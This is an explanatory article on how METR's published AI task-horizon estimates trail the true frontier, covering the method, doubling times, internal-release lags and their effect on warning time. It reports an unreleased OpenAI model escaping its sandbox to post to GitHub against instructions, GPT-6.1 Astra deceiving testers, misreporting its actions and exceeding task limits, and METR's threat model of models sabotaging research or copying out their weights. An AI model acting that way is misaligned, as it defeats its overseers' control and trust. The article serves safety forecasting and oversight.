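# How far published AI task-horizon estimates lag behind the true frontier

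## What a task horizon measures and which dates the chart shows

A task horizon measures an AI system's capability as a length of human working time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Researchers, investors and journalists now commonly use its chart of horizons to judge how fast AI is advancing. But the chart trails the *true frontier*, which is what the most capable system in existence at a given date, released or not, can do when testers draw out its full ability. It trails because companies use their models before releasing them, evaluations take time, and a first test can miss part of what a model can do.

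METR has about 30 staff and split off from another AI safety non-profit in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding. The large AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing.

### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task. It usually has to do this for long tasks. In the suite METR adopted in January 2026, only 5 of the 31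 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

Next comes the model. METR fits it with a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step as an agent, and launches six independent runs at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, explains the last step: METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In symbols,

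p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the predicted chance of success, h the 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. At t = h the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Suppose a model attempts equally many tasks at each of six lengths, with these invented results:

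| Human time for the task | Runs that succeed | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 14% |

The best fit has β of about 0.62. It crosses 50% at two hours, which is the model's 50% horizon even though the example has no two-hour task. It crosses 80% at about 25 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore nearly five times as long as the 80% horizon, and the ratio can be larger for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

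Task horizons measure difficulty in human time mainly because it predicts AI success well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its own paper, attributes this to agents failing more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step. But when Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, extra human time hardly made a task harder for an AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

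Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The comparison is with a person new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

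The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon badly overstates what AI does on real research tasks inside companies. Because of the lag, a published horizon may be too low for the newest model's performance on self-contained tasks and still be too high for its performance in everyday work.

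METR's horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The human times add further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate was far more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation. This is to be expected if the errors shift most models' horizons by a similar factor, and it is a reason to trust the chart's slope more than any single point.

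### How fast the horizon doubles

METR estimates horizons from a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, and has used three suites. The first, TH1, was used in the 2025 paper and had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many of eight hours or longer as TH1. METR introduced TH2 with the November 2026 update, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

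The growth to explain is large. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds in Lee's account of the chart, GPT-4 about 4 minutes (March 2023), o1 about 40 minutes (December 2024) and GPT-5 about 3 hours (August 2025). The doubling time, the time in which the best measured horizon doubles, compresses such a series into one number. That number depends heavily on where the series begins:

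| Trend measured from | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with TH1 values for the oldest models) | about 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

Three estimates of the task horizon's doubling time are in general use. The 2025 paper gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 release gave 89 days, or just under 3 months, for the period since 2024. Secondary reports of the November 2026 update give about 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold rise each year. That figure is provisional until checked against METR's own post. Newsroom America attributes a doubling every four months to the "original" chart, but this fits METR's trend since 2023, not the first paper's seven months. Anyone who quotes a doubling time needs to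 give its task suite and starting year.

The 2025 paper already suggested a doubling every 3 to 5 months from 2024 on, but, as the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* recalls, this rested on only six data points. Part of the speed-up measured later came from a change in the tasks. Under TH1.1 the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR attributes these shifts to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new suite. Some of the speed since 2024 may also reflect an easy stretch of the scale, because models of 2024 and early 2025 rose from about 5 minutes (GPT-4o) to about an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a range where Fithian's result suggests that longer tasks are hardly harder. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three separate metrics, although these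 too lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

A move from 89 days to 3.6 months would not by itself show that progress had slowed, because METR changed the suite, added models and corrected an error in its curve fitting between the two figures.

### Why people read the trend as a warning

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) states that the aim of measuring task horizons is to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Task length matters because an AI that can finish weeks of work unaided could also carry out a long harmful plan, or do much of the research needed to build its successor. An observer can choose a *threshold horizon* as the mark of dangerous autonomy and extend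 the trend to estimate the date when AI will reach it. The time until that date is the apparent warning.

Forecasters do work this way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the chart's influence, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even people who know the trend well can underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that the pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

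By contrast, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

### The dates in a model's life

All such forecasts start from the latest point on the chart, so it matters which event its date refers to. There are at least five candidates: the model's training ends, its developer's staff begin to use it, the public gets access, an evaluator tests it, and the evaluator publishes the result. The order can vary. For example, METR sometimes tests a model before its release, but its policy is to publish only once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. The *internal lead* is the time from the first substantial use inside the developer to public release. The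 *publication delay* is the time from public release to a published horizon.

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its public release date. In an invented example, a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, starts using it internally on 15 January and releases it to the public on 15 April. METR starts testing it on 1 May and publishes its horizon on 1 June. The internal lead, from first internal use to public release, is three months. The publication delay, from public release to the published horizon, is about six and a half weeks. The model is missing from the chart until 1 June, four and a half months after the developer started using it, and its point is then plotted at 15 April.

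In hindsight, the chart looks more up to date than it was. Anyone who looks at it in December sees a point in April and may assume that observers knew the figure in April. The chart also doesn't show the internal lead. The fitted slope doesn't reveal a constant delay either. If every model arrives the same number of months late, the whole curve shifts to the right and the doubling time stays the same. The slope would change only if the delay changed.

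Some models never get a point on the chart. METR warns that its reporting is not "a complete record of the most capable models", because it has limited capacity and chooses what to test partly by relevance to risk. After the May 2026 update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. The November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also presents evaluations of public models. METR does sometimes see results from unreleased models, as it did when Anthropic supplied them for METR's autumn 2026 review of the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

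The lag has several sources. Developers use models internally before anyone outside can test them. Evaluators have queues, and a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks even when it goes smoothly. The strongest models become too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR calls TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, scaffolds and computing budget, and better elicitation can later reveal that a published horizon was too low. Corrections to tasks or analysis can move a horizon in either direction. METR also skips some models, which adds to the lag when a skipped model is the best one available.

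## How a lag turns into lost warning time

Lags make the trend's date for the threshold horizon too late, and simple arithmetic shows by how many months. Let H be the published horizon of the latest measured model, H* the threshold horizon and T the doubling time in months. Getting from H to H* takes log₂(H*/H) doublings of T months each, so

apparent warning = T × log₂(H*/H)

The count starts on the measured model's release date, as on METR's chart.

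Suppose H is 16 hours, the point above which METR calls TH1.1 measurements unreliable, and H* is 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. This H* is close to the 167 hours METR used for a one-month horizon in 2025, when it projected that AI would reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Going from 16 to 160 hours takes 3.32 doublings. If the doubling time T is 3.6 months, the provisional figure from the November 2026 update, the apparent warning is 12.0 months.

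Warning time depends far more on the doubling time T than on the exact threshold H*. Raising H* to 320 hours adds one doubling time, or 3.6 months, whereas doubling T doubles the warning time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's 2025 projection, came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes, which is 7.4 doublings short of the one-month horizon of 167 hours. Models would reach that horizon in mid-2029 at seven months per doubling and in May 2027 at 3.6 months.

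### From apparent warning to remaining warning

If the developer has later models internally for L months before release, as it did with the measured one, it will have a model at the threshold L months before that model's release, so the observer has to subtract L months from the estimated warning time.

An elicitation gap acts on the horizon instead. If better tools or a larger computing budget would raise the model's horizon by a factor g, its real horizon is g × H, and the climb to H* is shorter by log₂ g doublings. That costs T × log₂ g months. Putting both losses together,

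remaining warning = T × log₂(H*/H) − L − T × log₂ g

With an invented lead of 3 months and an invented elicitation gap of 1.5, the example continues like this:

| Step | Months lost | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent warning, counted from the release date | – | 12.0 |
| Internal lead of 3 months | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Elicitation gap of 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Counting from a publication date one month after release | 1.0 | 5.9 |

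Suppose the model came out on 1 January and METR published its horizon on 1 February. The trend puts a public 160-hour model at the end of December, but by late July a developer's staff would already be using a model that can reach 160 hours when well elicited. Someone who sees the figure on 1 February and assumes they have twelve months from that day would have just under six.

The true frontier may already have crossed a threshold that the published trend places months away. In this example, the best internal model on the release date has a well-elicited horizon of H × g × 2^(L/T), which is 16 × 1.5 × 1.78, or about 43 hours. That is already past a threshold of one 40-hour week, which the published trend would not reach for almost five months.

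Subtracting all of L assumes that the model was as capable at first internal use as at release. If the developer kept training it in between, the early version was weaker and the real loss is smaller. The formula also assumes that g stays the same for later models.

Changing the evaluation software can change a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) ran the same TH1 tasks on its older evaluation system, Vivaria, and on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 minutes on Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 minutes on Inspect. At T = 3.6, the difference amounts to 2.2 months of warning for GPT-4o and about one month for o3. METR thinks these two models performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold. However, o3 did about equally well on both systems on the TH1.1 tasks (116 and 119 minutes), so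 a loss of one month is hard to distinguish from noise.

The same conversion, T × log₂ of a factor, expresses any error in a horizon in months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans 13.4 months, which is longer than the entire apparent warning time in the example. An observer can reduce this error by starting from the trend line fitted to many models instead of from the newest model's estimate.

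A large systematic error in the human times, which ErnestScribbler found to be a factor of 2.3, shifts this example by 4.3 months in either direction, while a 10% change in the doubling time shifts it by only 1.2 months. But the error in human times matters only if H* is measured in real working hours. If the observer defines the threshold on METR's own scale, for instance as ten times the horizon of a particular model, the error changes H and H* by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An elicitation gap doesn't cancel, because it changes what the model can do but not the threshold.

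### What faster doubling changes

A three-month internal lead shortens warning time by three months at any speed of progress. The capability gap that builds up during the lead is larger when progress is faster, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), where L is the length of the lead and T is the horizon's doubling time. An elicitation gap is a fixed factor, so it amounts to fewer months of lost warning when progress is fast.

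| Doubling time | Apparent warning (months) | Lost to a 3-month lead | Lost to an elicitation gap of 1.5 | Months left | Capability gap from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 1.35 times |
| 3.6 months | 12.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 1.78 times |
| 2.9 months | 9.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.05 times |

The elicitation gap removes about 18% of the apparent warning time at every speed, because the gap and the warning time are both proportional to the doubling time, T. The internal lead removes 13% at seven months per doubling, 25% at 3.6 months and 31% at 2.9 months. With these numbers, the internal lead becomes the larger loss when doubling takes less than about five months.

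These calculations treat T as constant over the whole climb, which is a strong assumption. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes, which favours a constant T in the range that matters here, but TH1.1 has few very long tasks, so the stretch from 16 to 160 hours is largely untested. The pace of progress may also change. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to seven-month doublings, and if that came at the start of the climb, 12 months of apparent warning would become 23. The post also runs the conversion in the opposite direction, calculating that two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than the old seven-month pace would have, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at that pace.

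### A displaced curve and a stale last point

An internal lead places every point on the curve too far to the right, and an elicitation gap places every point too low. Extrapolating from those points carries both errors forward. If the trend is a steady exponential, readers can't distinguish the two errors from the chart alone. With a doubling time of T = 3.6 months, for example, a curve that is three months late looks exactly like one that is too low by a factor of 1.78.

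Publication delay doesn't shift the curve, because each point is still plotted at the model's release date. It only makes the last visible point out of date. While the trend is steady, this doesn't affect a forecast extrapolated from release dates. In the example, the forecast is the release date plus 12.0 months whether METR publishes after a week or after three months. Skipping a model altogether doesn't affect the forecast either, provided the other points still determine the line.

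A reader who counts warning time from the publication date loses time equal to the whole delay. This mistake is easy to make because the news appears on that day. Another mistake is to assume the latest data point shows what AI can do now. If the newest measured model came out three months ago and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best public model should now have a horizon 1.78 times as long.

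When the trend breaks, even careful readers lose some warning time to publication delay. Suppose that the doubling time inside a developer drops from 7 months to 3.6, and that the internal lead is three months and the publication delay is one month. Four months after the change, the newest published horizon belongs to a model that staff first used on the day of the change, so the chart does not yet show the new pace. By then the internal frontier has grown by a factor of 2.16, while the old trend predicts 1.49.

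A single high estimate may be noise, so it takes several more after the first to establish that growth has sped up. In early 2026, commenters under *METR Time Horizons* were still arguing over whether growth had changed after o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. One saw a return to the earlier, slower slope in the 80% horizons. Another replied that the 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown, and wanted to wait for two more generations of models. Information from inside a company can shorten the wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that many forecasters reconsidered their timelines in November 2026 after METR reported on its investigation at Anthropic.

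### Whether release dates are a sound anchor

In May 2025, participants in an online forum argued over whether a trend based on release dates means anything, since companies choose those dates. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, 98 days after it first announced o1. One participant asked what would have happened if METR had tested o3 then. The horizon would have risen from about 40 minutes to 1.5 hours, doubling every 84 days. At that pace, a model with a horizon of about 4.6 hours would have been due by early May 2025, but nobody knew of one. Progress would have looked well behind schedule, whereas with o3 dated to April it looked ahead of the seven-month trend. The participant concluded that whether AI seemed fast or slow depended on when METR happened to get access, and that the trend therefore didn't describe a real process.

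A reply, apparently from a member of METR's team, pointed out that the fit uses public release dates and that test or announcement dates would be more arbitrary. A single point can be off by a couple of months or a factor of two, for example because a company changes its schedule or a model works poorly with METR's scaffold. Two points are too few to estimate a slope, but these errors average out over many models. Someone else noted that the December version of o3 seemed to be a different model from the one OpenAI released in April, in which case a December test would not have measured the released model. The objector then withdrew part of the argument, because o3 fell roughly on the trend once GPT-2 and GPT-3 were left out. That trend had a doubling time of about 130 days, almost exactly METR's later TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

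The defenders were right about the slope. The choice of dates affects a line through a dozen models much less than it affects a pair. By public release, o1 and o3 are 132 days apart, which gives a doubling every 113 days instead of every 84. The defenders' case is weaker on timing. One of them accepted that the trend wouldn't date events to within six months, and thought this was fine. Six months was less than one doubling when the horizon doubled every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, which is also half of the 12-month warning in the example.

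Averaging removes only random variation in the wait before release. If the wait grows steadily from one model to the next, the error grows along the curve and changes its slope.

### How a growing lead hides speed

Imagine two models that a developer's staff first use twelve months apart. The developer releases the earlier one after one month and the later one after four. The public sees the first model in month 1 and the second in month 16, so twelve months of internal progress take up fifteen months on the chart. The horizon has doubled just as many times, and each doubling looks 25% longer. In general, if the lead grows by ΔL months over Δt months of internal progress,

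measured doubling time = T × (1 + ΔL/Δt)

An internal doubling time of 3.6 months then looks like 4.5 months in the public series. If the company's internal doubling time had fallen from 4.5 months to 3.6 just as the lead began to grow, the public series would show no change.

This error adds to the loss from the lead itself. Suppose the second model has a horizon of 16 hours, ignoring the elicitation gap. The observer multiplies 3.32 doublings by 4.5 months per doubling and expects a public 160-hour model in 14.9 months. That is correct for the public release if the lead keeps growing at the same rate. Inside the company, the same increase takes 12.0 months and began four months before the release, so only 8.0 months remain until the company has a 160-hour model. The observer overestimates the remaining time by about seven months, although the lead was only four months at the last release.

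A shrinking lead makes progress look faster than it is. If the lead falls from four months to one over twelve months of progress, the chart shows that progress in nine months, and a doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 2.7. Progress can therefore appear to accelerate when a company starts releasing its models sooner, even if its research is no faster. A changing elicitation gap also distorts the slope. If testers measure the full horizon at the start of a year but underestimate it by a factor of 1.5 at the end, the chart shows 2.7 doublings instead of 3.3, and the doubling time T looks like 4.4 months instead of 3.6.

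Public release data can't separate a change in the speed of research from a change in how long companies hold their models back, however the data are handled. Epoch AI repeated its analysis of whether progress has accelerated with four treatments of the release series. One counted only models that beat all earlier ones, and another counted only the main numbered releases of three large developers. A third carried the best score forward day by day, and the last drew straight lines between record models, so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held under all four, which is good evidence that the rhythm of releases didn't create the acceleration. But separating research speed from release delays takes dates and scores from inside the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues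 that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still believe its pace had not changed, apart from one jump, and that its internal models ruled this out.

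## How long models are used inside companies before release

Companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model, so outsiders usually use other dates, such as when training ended or when a tester got access, to estimate how long the model was in internal use before release. For models released in 2025 and 2026, these dates suggest a few weeks to about three months. Companies have also kept some of their strongest models from the public altogether.

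### What fills the time

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Much of the ability that task horizons measure comes from this later training, so a model that has only been pretrained may still be a poor agent.

Safety work overlaps with the later training. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Testing by outsiders takes much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published dates, mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. An AI model did the research, and miclchen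 spot-checked it. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days to test Opus 4.6. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, apparently the longest access on record among recent models.

The company must also build the model into its products and find the computing capacity to serve it. A model that is affordable for a few thousand employees may be far too expensive for millions of customers. gentic.news gives a second-hand account, from a press report, that OpenAI cancelled its video generator Sora to free capacity for GPT-5.5. Companies can also avoid the cost by distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected companies to release only the cheaper models, partly because rivals could distil the large one if it were public. The internal lead would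 then have no end date, because the public would never get the model that staff use.

Companies also have a commercial reason to wait. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, a company that sells access to it gives competitors the same help. But a company that waits earns nothing from the model in the meantime and may lose customers to a rival.

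Security concerns became a major cause of delay in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

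Security measures that also slow a company's own work don't necessarily lengthen the lead. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company temporarily stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI writes that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such a delay holds back the next internal model as well as the next public one. According to its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, a check for behaviour its developers don't want, which Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. This postpones the first internal use, which shortens the lead if the release date stays the same.

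### Which date to count from

Even for a well-known model like GPT-4, the length of the gap before release depends on the starting event. OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before the release in March 2023, but staff had the model for six months, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The uncertainty is much larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier. A participant in an online discussion noted that he didn't say which of two versions he meant. The gap between training and release was 2 to 5 months if he meant the June 2024 version, and 6 to 9 months if he meant the October version. He also didn't say whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or of all training.

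Papers define "internal use" differently. Several count any model that only the developer's staff can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes counting only models that do privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and calling the others "unreleased". The distinction is useful for measuring the lead because a model that a few people are still testing belongs to the true frontier but isn't yet speeding up the company's research.

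An early internal version of a model can be considerably weaker than the released one. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-4o snapshots "at different stages of training" from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, and METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one released. Suppose staff begin using a model three months before release, when its horizon is 12 hours, and further training raises this to 16 hours by release. If the public trend doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 16 hours at release, it was at about 9 hours when staff started. The early version's horizon was therefore 1.34 times the trend, which put it 1.5 months ahead rather than three.

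The error can also go in the other direction, because a company may release a smaller or more restricted model than the one it uses internally. For example, only a small group of trusted testers still had access to Astra's strongest cyber capabilities after the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why risk can begin before release

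The best starting date also depends on the danger in question. METR set out the argument in January 2025, in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*. Safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before the public could use it. METR compared this to crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the people who use the product. A powerful AI can also harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

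- Thieves can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This risk begins as soon as the weights exist, and the company can't remove it by switching off public access.
- Employees can misuse the model in secret, which becomes possible with the first internal access.
- The model itself can pursue goals its developers never intended. As an agent inside the company it could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR thinks this could happen even during training.

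METR therefore recommended that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, similarly recommended in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies check a model for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) before using it internally.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later, small example of the third danger. The company had told an unreleased model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. Little harm came of it, but the model got past its restrictions before any customer could use it.

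METR accepted that testing before release can prevent misuse by customers, and that keeping a model secret gives some protection. Its argument doesn't establish how capable a model has to be before internal use is dangerous. But it does show that the date of first substantial internal use is the one that matters for predicting loss of control, which METR's horizons are meant to help with. The release date matters for misuse by customers. A model that can evade control or do much of the research for its successor can do so as soon as it is in substantial internal use, so a warning timed to the release date comes too late.

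### Dated cases

The table lists cases with at least one public date before release. "Documented" means the developer, or a work on internal use, gives the period or the status of the model. "Inferred" means the gap is based on some other event. Outside testing dates come from miclchen's list.

| Model | Earliest dated event | Release or last known status | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, about August 2022 | Released March 2023 | About 7 months; 6 months of internal availability | Documented |
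| GPT-4o | Outside testers get snapshots, early March 2024 | Released 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months | Inferred |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, from Amodei's remark | Released June 2024, new version October 2024 | 2 to 9 months | Inferred |
| o1 | Precursor exists, November 2023 | Preview released September 2024 | About 10 months | Inferred |
| o3 | OpenAI announces it, December 2024 | Released April 2025 | About 4 months | Inferred; probably a different version |
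| GPT-5 | METR gets a first version, 10 July 2025 | Released 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks | Inferred |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK testing starts, 13 November 2025 | Released 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | Inferred |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research gets a first version, 24 January 2026 | Released 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | Inferred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Available to staff | Announced 7 April 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Documented |
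| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reportedly ends, 24 March 2026 | Released in the second half of April 2026 | About 3 to 5 weeks | Inferred, weak source |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI announces a result, about May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months | Documented |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slows its release, 7 August 2026 | Staged release from 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Inferred |
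| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests by September 2026 | Shelved 28 September 2026 | No end date | Documented |

The date when outside testers received a model gives a minimum for how long the company had it before release, because testers can only receive a model that already exists. The end of pretraining gives a rough maximum for the internal lead, because staff can't do much with the model earlier. The two can be far apart, as with OpenAI's o1. METR received the o1 preview nine days before its launch, but Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get* that the project known as "Q*" existed by November 2023, ten months before the launch. Ten months is probably too long an estimate of the internal lead, though, since the existence of a precursor doesn't show that staff were using anything like the finished model.

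GPT-5.5 is the only recent model in the table with both a minimum and a maximum for the time between internal availability and release. The biosecurity group SecureBio started testing it on 2 April, so OpenAI had a testable version at least two weeks before release. Kim (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Developer Guide* that OpenAI finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" on 24 March. Kim expected Spud to be released as GPT-6, but gentic.news identifies it as GPT-5.5. If the date is right, OpenAI took no more than about five weeks to go from the end of pretraining to release, compared with seven months for GPT-4. The guide is weak evidence for such a large change because it gets the model's name wrong.

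*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the six-week figure for Claude Mythos Preview and describes internal use before release as generally lasting weeks or months. It is debatable whether OpenAI's long-running model was in "substantial use". The model was part of the company's frontier for at least two months, but few staff had access, and the company suspended that access for a time after the model misbehaved.

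OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also exceeded the limits of its tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had nevertheless become better at finishing complex work, and that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model and might use it in later versions of GPT-6. Its capabilities may therefore reach the public under another name, but until then METR's chart will have no point for it.

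Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It said these include "Model 2", which its staff use heavily.

### Is the usual lead short or long?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks competition keeps the lead short. In the post with Anders, he estimates something broader, the value of the private information he would get from a job at a leading AI company. He would value it as much as knowing now what he would otherwise know in 2.5 months. The AI company staff he has asked give a similar median, but he says he is unsure and would like to see a proper survey.

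Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure covers all knowledge useful for making AI go well. He considers knowledge of safety work and of how a company behaves the most important part, followed by knowledge of what models can do. He doubts that insiders learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies now release most models soon after finishing training and tests. He also already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, so the figure would be higher for someone without such contacts. An employee sees mainly one company's secrets and has to wait for news of the others like everyone else. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the internal lead, although the two may be similar.

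The public can also learn about a model before it is released. Shlegeris points out that Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after internal use began, although it had no plans for a general release. Delaney and colleagues put the gap at six weeks or more. Those results make the model's capabilities less surprising to forecasters, even if the model remains internal.

People in online discussions often assume a longer lead of about six months. In one discussion, a participant used this figure as a rule of thumb, and another replied that internal models are several months ahead only on some benchmarks. The second participant's example was the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad well before any public OpenAI model was expected to, but they doubted that OpenAI's staff used it much. If staff rarely used it, the model extended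 the true frontier without creating an internal lead.

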